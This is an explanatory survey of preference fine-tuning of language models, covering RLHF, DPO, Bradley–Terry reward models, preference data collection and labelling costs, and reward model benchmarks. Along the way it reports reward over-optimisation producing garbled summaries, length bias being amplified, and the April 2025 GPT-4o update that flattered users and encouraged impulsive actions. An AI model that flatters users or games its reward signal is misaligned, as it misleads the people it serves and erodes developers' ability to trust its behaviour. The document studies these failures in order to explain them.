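# Preference fine-tuning of language models: RLHF, direct preference optimisation and their data and compute requirements

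## What preference fine-tuning is and where it comes in training

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use it after the model has learned to produce fluent text, and usually after it has learned from examples how to respond to instructions. It is now one of several stages of post-training, which is all the training that follows the first long pass over web text. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In RLHF, developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgements, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. In DPO, they adjust the language model on the judged pairs themselves, without a reward model.

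### What imitation leaves undone

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it produces an answer by repeating this step one token at a time (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. For example, an answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. Long answers have very small probabilities, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and training moves probability from some answers to others.

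Pretraining fits these probabilities to a huge body of text, most of it from the web. A pretrained model that receives a question may continue with more questions instead of answering, because web pages often contain lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes untruthful, toxic and unhelpful output to this gap between predicting a web page and following an instruction.

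Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect good answers and train the model to imitate them, closes much of the gap. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the imitation objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to assign probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones. And during SFT the model only continues text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike any demonstration.

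Comparisons help because judging is easier than writing. Someone who could not write an excellent summary of a post can often see which of two summaries is more faithful to it. The answers being compared also usually come from the model itself, so the judgements address mistakes it actually makes, and the model is no longer limited by the skill of the people who wrote the demonstrations. However, a comparison provides less information than a demonstration, because it gives a single yes or no rather than a target for every token. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons at a time by asking labellers to rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The early work did not settle whether comparisons beat demonstrations for the same money. In *learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of the 2020 study, the researchers note that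 for cost reasons they never tried spending a similar budget on high-quality demonstrations.

The resulting unit of data is the *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, define a preference dataset as a collection of such prompts, each with its chosen and rejected answers.

### From choices to scores

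A pair records which answer won, but not by how much. To get from a pile of such results to a score for any single answer, most work in the field assumes the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. When two answers have equal scores, the person has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer is 73% when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their dataset.

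The assumption is convenient but fairly strong. It reduces everything that matters about an answer to one number, so it cannot represent a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If half the labellers prefer brevity and the other half prefer detail, the model gives a short answer and a detailed one equal chances of being preferred, even though each labeller may have a firm and consistent view.

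### The shared objective

With a score in hand, training could simply push the policy towards whatever scores highest. In practice developers hold it back. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference fine-tuning, the *reference model*, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where x is a prompt and y an answer that the policy generates. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. To compute it, one takes answers from the policy, divides the probability the policy gives each answer by the probability the reference model gives it, takes the logarithm and averages. The result is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model makes unlikely.

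The weight β sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward. Suppose the policy gives an answer twenty times the probability that the reference model gives it. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is about 0.3 at β = 0.1 and about 3 at β = 1. If the answer scores one point above the usual, it has a net gain of about 0.7 in the first case and a net loss of about 2 in the second. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes much of RLHF research as the study of how best to use a "KL budget" of this kind.

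Without the reward term, the policy would stay at the reference model and go on imitating demonstrations, good and bad. The KL term keeps it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. A reward model is trained on a limited range of answers, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty partly to keep the policy inside that range, and partly to stop it from collapsing onto a single way of answering. When they weakened the penalty, one of the resulting summaries, of a post by a man wondering whether to take up gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The reward model scored text like this highly but the labellers did not, a problem usually called over-optimisation.

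DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF but without a separate reward model. In practice, the two differ mostly in where the answers come from. *Offline* training uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand, as DPO does in its plain form. *Online* training uses answers that the current policy has just generated. RLHF is online in this sense even when all the human judgements were made months earlier, because the reward model scores the new answers in place of human labellers.

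The reward can also come from a program that checks the model's output, rather than from anyone's preferences. The program can check whether the final number in a sum is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. This is called a *verifiable reward*. It can be used in the same training process, and it is very important in the later history.

### Two founding experiments

OpenAI researchers chose summarisation for their 2020 study because there was no good automatic measure of a summary's quality. They took 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary written by its poster, and fine-tuned language models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to imitate those summaries. Labellers then read posts with two candidate summaries and picked the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and optimised the policy against it with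 PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger with only supervised training, the figure was 43%. The larger preference-tuned policy reached about 70%, partly because labellers liked longer summaries and the policies had come to write the longest ones the rules allowed. OpenAI reported 65% after correcting for length. The gain also carried over to news articles, which the policies had not been trained to summarise.

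The human summaries may be a weak baseline, since Reddit users wrote them quickly, in a line or two. Labellers gave the top score on a seven-point scale to 23% of the human summaries, 20% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 45% of those from the preference-tuned policy of the same size. The comparison between the two models is more informative, because they differ only in the preference stage.

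Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, extended the method from one task to nearly any request a customer might make. Their InstructGPT models started from versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. About 40 screened contractors wrote demonstrations for the SFT stage and ranked answers for the reward model. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions. The team then trained the models using PPO with a KL penalty. They mixed in some ordinary pretraining updates because RLHF alone had lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

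Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

These comparisons set a fully tuned model against an untuned one, so they measure the combined effect of the demonstrations and the preferences. The preference stage did have an effect of its own, since labellers preferred the models with SFT alone to GPT-3, and preferred those that had also gone through PPO to both. The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because people had written them for models of that kind, but the results barely changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred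 InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is some evidence that the models had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people. It is not much evidence about people outside these groups, and the researchers themselves wrote that they had aligned the models to "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves.

### Training recipes from 2022 to 2026

InstructGPT's sequence of SFT, reward model training and reinforcement learning became the standard recipe. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November, Lambert (2026) treats it as the first of four periods and judges that recipes have changed more in the past year than in the three years before. At first, developers changed the recipe mainly by repeating steps. For Llama 2, in July 2023, Meta ran several rounds of RLHF with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

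By 2024, post-training had more stages, and open recipes were using simpler optimisers. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe how Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds without online reinforcement learning. Each round used a reward model to select the best of several generated answers, then SFT on those answers, then DPO. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from November 2024, used SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then a short phase of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. According to Lambert, the preference stage had the most effect on the model's conversational style, and the last phase improved core skills such as mathematics. This order is still common. *WildTrace* (2026), an October study of training-data detection, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as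 the typical components of post-training.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a small third phase in Tülu 3, became the main stage of training for R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek ran this stage until scores stopped improving. It then built an SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples, largely by filtering the resulting model's own output. The final round of training used preference-based reward models for general requests and automatic checks for reasoning.

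Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share of post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. The estimate does not separate preference training from the rest of post-training. Lambert attributes the growth to factors such as tasks that run for hours and the cost of automated graders, so human preference data probably accounts for little of it.

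In 2026 recipes, developers often train a separate specialist model for each domain and then merge the specialists into one model, because training mathematics, coding and tool use in a single run had begun to improve one skill but weaken another. The merging method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, first appeared in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The student model generates an answer, the specialist for that domain supplies its own probability for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. This gives the student a training signal at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one per answer. In Xiaomi's tests, the merged model matched or beat its best teacher on most benchmarks. On the two benchmarks that measure general chat quality, its score rose from 50.0 to 54.1 for hard prompts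 but fell from 90.1 to 86.2 for creative writing.

In several of these recipes, preference fine-tuning produces one of the specialists. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from NVIDIA, describes more than ten teachers, including a chat teacher trained with repeated rounds of RLHF. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that, for a smaller model from October, the RLHF teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of merging and 30% in the second. NVIDIA aimed the second stage partly at chat quality because chat had improved more slowly than reasoning and tool use.

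Other teams have stopped using human comparisons entirely or almost entirely. Xiaomi had a strong language model grade answers for helpfulness and safety against written rubrics. For its V4 models, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs a single score, and trained the policy itself to judge answers against rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

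Developers have not settled on a single recipe. Lambert and Timbers list leading models, including Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, whose developers did not use this kind of merging. The position of the preference stage varies even among NVIDIA's models. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF follows two other stages of reinforcement learning, as a finishing step for instruction-following and the quality of interaction. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), from the same month, a stage built on DPO is the first of five. Its labels record whether an answer was correct, so it trains on chosen and rejected answers even though nobody expressed a preference between them.

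## Collecting preference data and what it costs

To collect preference data, a developer chooses prompts, samples two or more answers to each, and has people or a language model judge which answer is better. The developer's choices affect the price of a comparison and what the policy learns from it.

### Prompts, answers and instructions

The prompts should resemble what users will ask. Customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues had labellers write the first prompts. When customers' prompts became available, the team removed near-duplicates and took at most 200 from any one customer. Teams without customers can use public chat logs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open dataset from NVIDIA, draws its prompts from two such collections, balancing them by topic, complexity or language. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones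 and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers write prompts while chatting with the model. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked one to continue with. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and the resulting dataset is usually called HH-RLHF.

The answers can come from the model being trained or from other models. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and took the two answers to each prompt from different ones. A developer with one model to improve usually wants that model's own answers. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and sampled answers from the latest version of the model, to keep the reward model within the range where its scores are reliable. Preference data therefore goes out of date as the policy improves, though it doesn't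 become useless. Meta kept older public datasets in the mix and saw no harm from them. Lambert considers answers from the developer's own family of models the best data for training, but says the need for them is not well documented.

Teams differ a lot in how much guidance they give annotators. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what was helpful or harmful, but told them that lying isn't helpful. They didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Wang and colleagues gave annotators detailed guidelines and required them to explain each choice in a sentence or two. Annotators could search the web but not use a language model. Teams sometimes also have to tell annotators which goal takes priority when goals conflict. For potentially harmful requests, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness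 first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

### Choices and ratings

An annotator can choose the better of two answers, say how much better it is, or rate each answer separately. According to Lambert, most developers train on choices and keep ratings as supplementary information. A choice only requires the annotator to rank two answers, whereas ratings are comparable only if annotators use the scale in the same way.

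A graded choice contains more information than a binary one, but teams often discard the extra information. Bai and colleagues let workers express a strength of preference, then dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally strong. Meta used four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure", and trained its reward model to leave a wider gap between the two scores when the annotator saw a bigger difference. This improved the helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart.

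Grades also depend on who gives them. Wang and colleagues used a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero. Annotators from one vendor tended to give firm judgements, while those from the vendor that handled the multilingual prompts more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

Ratings are common when a language model judges the answers. In UltraFeedback, an influential dataset from October 2023, GPT-4 rated four answers to each prompt. Developers turned the ratings into preference pairs by matching the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

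### Agreement and the limit it sets on reward models

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a preference label usually has no correct value to check it against, because annotators may legitimately want different things. Teams instead measure how often two people choose the same answer from the same pair, where guessing would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group 77.3%. Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73% agreement for summaries. Bai and colleagues, who did not select workers for agreement, found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Picking the best of four answers is harder. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, and with hired labellers on 46% for summaries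 and 38% for a sentiment task.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and removing pairs on which even those three differed widely. The figure therefore describes the cleaned dataset and can't be compared with the percentages above.

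When each test label comes from a single annotator, disagreement between annotators limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. Suppose a fraction p of annotators prefers the more popular answer in a pair. Two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a perfect reward model, which always picks the more popular answer, matches a random annotator with probability p. If every pair were equally hard, agreement of 72.6% would imply p ≈ 0.84 and a limit of 84%. At the other extreme, if annotators were unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit would equal the agreement rate of 72.6%. The true limit lies between these two values.

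Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had contributed to the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. This is about as accurate as another labeller would have been. An accuracy of 95% on labels like these would be a reason to suspect that the test was flawed.

Collecting several labels per pair makes the combined label more reliable, because individual errors partly cancel out. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, at three times the labelling effort. When the researchers discussed comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from details someone had missed, although discussion can also produce agreement by persuasion.

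### How large real datasets are

Humans labelled most of the early datasets, but AI labelling appeared almost at once. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic combined 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness with 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness made by a language model using written principles. The largest collection here, from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), relies on human supervision for quality and on AI judges, guided by the human work, for volume. In *RightDiff* (2026), a large model wrote detailed judgements of pairs that already had labels, and the researchers discarded the judgements that contradicted the labels. The figure for UltraFeedback's size comes from *RLAIF vs RLHF*, an article by the data vendor OpenTrain.

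| Dataset and source | Date | Size | Who or what labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | March 2022 | 33,000 prompts with 4–9 ranked answers each | About 40 contractors |
| HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues | April 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers |
| *Constitutional AI* | December 2022 | About 318,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers (43%), a language model (57%) |
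| *Llama 2* | July 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons | Paid annotators |
| UltraFeedback, OpenTrain | October 2023 | About 64,000 prompts with 4 rated answers each | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | March 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | Over 6,400 annotators, 3–5 per comparison |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | July 2025 | 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated | People and AI judges |
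| *RightDiff* | November 2026 | About 109,000 pairs | Existing labels, with judgements by Qwen3.5 |

These sizes don't all measure the same thing. InstructGPT's rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but pairs from the same ranking share answers, so the information in them overlaps heavily. HelpSteer3-Preference has few comparisons because at least three people had to judge each one.

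Researchers still use small preference datasets. NVIDIA trained the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) on 82,000 pairs, including the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) has a training set of 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which come with critiques derived from human critiques.

### What a comparison costs

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) estimated that comparing two short summaries costs $0.67 with a human annotator and $0.06 with GPT-4. The human figure is for reading 304 words at Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words. The AI figure covers two calls to the model, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, at OpenAI's prices at the time. Both estimates use list prices rather than actual bills, and leave out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labelling.

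Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI comparison costs less than $0.01. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives prices for labelling opinions in text, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives prices for labelling hate speech. These are a useful check on the general price level, but both tasks are simpler and take less reading than comparing two long answers.

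| What the price buys | Source | Price each | 300,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison of summaries, 2023 | Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $201,000 |
| AI comparison of summaries, 2023 | Lee and colleagues | $0.06 | $18,000 |
| Human comparison, 2026 | Lambert | $1 to over $10 | $300,000 to over $3 million |
| AI comparison, 2026 | Lambert | Under $0.01 | Under $3,000 |
| Crowd sentiment label | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | £0.41 (about $0.55) | About $164,000 |
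| Sentiment label by GPT-5.2 Pro | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | $0.36 | $108,000 |
| Sentiment label by a self-hosted model | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | $0.0025 | $750 |
| Human hate-speech label | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 | $24,900 |
| Hate-speech label by GPT-5.2 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.001 | $300 |

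Preference labels from a top AI model cost nearly as much as a crowdworker's if the model uses about 10,000 tokens per example, as the GPT-5.2 Pro estimate assumes. Most of the saving from AI labelling comes from using a cheaper model or having it generate fewer tokens before each label.

Human labels usually cost more than the quoted price, because the developer also pays for labels it can't use. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret the word "they", crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 per 100 usable examples after the researchers excluded unreliable workers. At the same rate of loss, labels quoted at $300,000 would cost about $680,000. If the $300,000 covers one judgement per comparison at $1 each, three judgements per comparison would cost $900,000 before any losses.

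Lambert describes a smaller vendor contract as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Teams expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones, while the buyer and vendor are still working out what they want. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model.

### What AI feedback saves and what it copies

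AI labels save time as well as money, and on some tasks they appear to train a policy just as effectively as human labels. Lee and colleagues compared policies trained on each kind of label. In summarisation, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on human labels to the SFT model 73% of the time, and the policy trained on AI labels to the SFT model 71% of the time. When the two policies were compared directly, they tied. In harmless dialogue, evaluators judged 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, and 76% from the one trained on human labels.

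The evidence that the AI labels were as good as human ones is weaker. The AI labeller matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, and Lee and colleagues compared this with a human agreement rate of 73–77%. But they had kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, which made the AI's test easier. On helpfulness, its best agreement rate was 69%. The policies were also small, so it is unclear whether AI labels would do as well for a much stronger policy.

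AI judges also make errors. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, their largest judge chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. Their smallest did so in 56% of pairs and favoured the second. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduces this bias but doubles the labelling cost. Models also tend to prefer their own answers and those of models trained to write like them. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about UltraFeedback, and add that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can only be as accurate as GPT-4's judgement.

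Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many labels. Bias does not, and a million labels from a judge that overrates confident answers would only teach the reward model more reliably that confidence is good. (Human labels aren't free of shared biases either, as length shows.)

A mixed approach makes sense on this account. Lambert cites research in which people labelled the hardest comparisons and a model labelled the rest. Simply combining the two kinds of label may not help, since Lee and colleagues tried it for summaries and found no improvement over human labels alone. For image tasks, *MM-RLHF* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at comparing answers, though that model is now old. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as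 a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, but they publish too little to show how large that advantage is.

### How a bias reaches the model

Training can greatly amplify a slight bias in the labels. If annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives the longer answer a reward about 0.4 higher (ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4). The policy that maximises reward minus β × KL multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, apart from a constant. At β = 0.1, the extra 0.4 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e⁴, or about 55. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, this policy would choose the longer one 98% of the time. Real training moves towards this policy but usually stops short of it.

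In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the SFT model's summaries averaged 132 characters, against 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. A statistical correction for length lowered the win rate over the SFT model from 73% to 61% with human labels and from 71% to 59% with AI labels. Length therefore accounted for more than half of the margin above 50% with both kinds of label. In helpful dialogue, the same correction lowered the win rates by only two or three percentage points.

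A preference for agreement is harder to detect than a preference for length, because a program can count words but can't easily tell whether praise is deserved. People tend to like answers that support what they already think, and labelling instructions seldom mention this. The risk is probably greater when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Lambert raises this as an open question and notes that separating the two roles makes it impractical to collect long conversations.

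Ordinary users can also act as annotators by giving feedback on responses. Their labels cost almost nothing, but nobody can check each judgement. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentive each user is and filtering out careless ones. This would reduce noise, but attentive users can still prefer flattering responses.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to a failure at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on these ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

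The update also did well in standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy and to allow behaviour problems to block a release. It also promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

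OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up reward. Still, the user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured the same approval that the new reward had encouraged.

### Which demands rise as models improve

As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt may all be good, which makes it harder for people to choose between them. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with a person's, but about 65% when both summaries came from the same preference-tuned policy. If all pairs within each group were equally hard, a single label would match the majority view 89% of the time for the first kind of pair and 77% for the second. Taking the majority of three labels would raise the 77% to 87%, so close comparisons need about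 three times as many labels for similar reliability.

Reward models are also less accurate on close comparisons. In *Llama 2*, the safety reward model was right on 94% of safety pairs that annotators marked "significantly better" and on 55% of those they marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Bai and colleagues also found lower accuracy on pairs in which both answers scored highly, but they note that the training data contained fewer such answers, which could explain part of the drop. Developers can avoid some close comparisons by choosing more informative pairs.

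Answers and conversations have also grown longer. From HelpSteer2-Preference in October 2024 to its successor in March 2025, the average context grew from 711 to 2,638 characters and the average answer from 1,483 to 1,695. At Google Cloud's 2023 price per word, and assuming six characters to a word, the cost of reading one comparison would have risen from about $1.35 to $2.20. Most of the increase is in the context, and Wang and colleagues had changed where many of their prompts came from, so the datasets don't show how much of the growth is due to better models.

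The case for expert annotators is plausible, but the evidence is mostly that companies hire them. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science questions, software engineering experience for code and fluency for other languages. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. Reward models trained on their data scored about ten points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks, but the dataset was also four times larger than its predecessor and covered more kinds of task, so the gain can't be credited to expertise alone. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence comparing real specialists with language models playing that role. DeepSeek and Xiaomi have moved to AI judges with written rubrics, so as models improve, developers may buy fewer human comparisons but need more expertise for each one.

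## Training a reward model and optimising against it

In RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's new answers in place of human labellers, so developers train and test it before reinforcement learning begins.

### From language model to reward model

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, the last layer turns the network's internal state into one value for each token in the vocabulary, and these values become the probabilities of the next token. Ouyang and colleagues replaced this layer in their SFT model so that the model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the answer's score r.

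The rest of the network keeps what it learned in earlier training, so the choice of starting model matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting models. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than Llama-based reward models ten times their size.

For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the annotator's choice:

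loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gives to the rejected answer being preferred, which is 50%, 12% and 88% in these three cases. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore affect training more than pairs it already ranks correctly. Some of the wrongly ranked pairs are ones the annotator mislabelled, so a reward model that trains for too long can start to memorise labelling errors.

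For this reason, developers have usually trained reward models on the data only once. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helps, and eight of their eighteen best models used one. A third pass rarely helped, and at a high learning rate every extra pass lowered the score.

Pairs from the same ranking share answers. If the developer shuffles them into the dataset as though they were independent, the reward model trains on the same answers repeatedly in a single pass and overfits. Lambert describes the solution used for InstructGPT, which was to put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and average their losses. Each prompt then has equal weight, however many answers the labeller ranked.

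Some newer reward models keep the language model's last layer and write out a judgement. *EnGRICH* uses one to compare answers two at a time in a tournament, then converts each answer's rank into a reward, from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

### Testing a reward model

The simplest test of a reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing gives 50%, and disagreement between annotators keeps the maximum well below 100%. Benchmark designers can avoid much of this disagreement by using answers that are clearly right or wrong. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, for which guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from previously unreleased real conversations, so a reward model is unlikely to have trained on them.

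The benchmark covers six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The best model in Malik and colleagues' comparison, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

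A reward model's benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how well the model works in practice. Benchmark scores predict this well for *best-of-N sampling*, where the policy generates several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers.

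Training is a different matter. The same team used 17 reward models to train one policy, the SFT version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. These are five of the results:

| Starting point of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
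| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, high learning rate, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, lowest-scoring | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark identified the very poor reward models, some of which the team had deliberately trained on reversed labels, but it hardly predicted which of the decent ones would produce better policies. A reward model scoring 49.8 produced as good a policy as one scoring 67.9, and the highest-scoring reward model barely improved the policy at all. Malik and colleagues attribute that last result to the reward model having started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy did. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also did worse. For each reward model, the team reported the best checkpoint from several settings, which probably hides some differences between the decent ones. They recommend applying a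 high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

One theoretical reason for the mismatch is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, learning is slow even if the ranking is perfect. A reward model can also separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly, so the best reward model depends on the policy. This is consistent with the lineage result but doesn't prove that lineage matters for this reason.

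Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm to training, and a few even help. Its measure, which weights mistakes by their likely harm, usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *R-Align* (2026) scores reward models that write out their reasons, and counts a judgement as correct only when both the verdict and the reasons are sound. On one dataset, this stricter score correlated at 0.947 with the quality of the trained policies, while verdict accuracy alone predicted it poorly.

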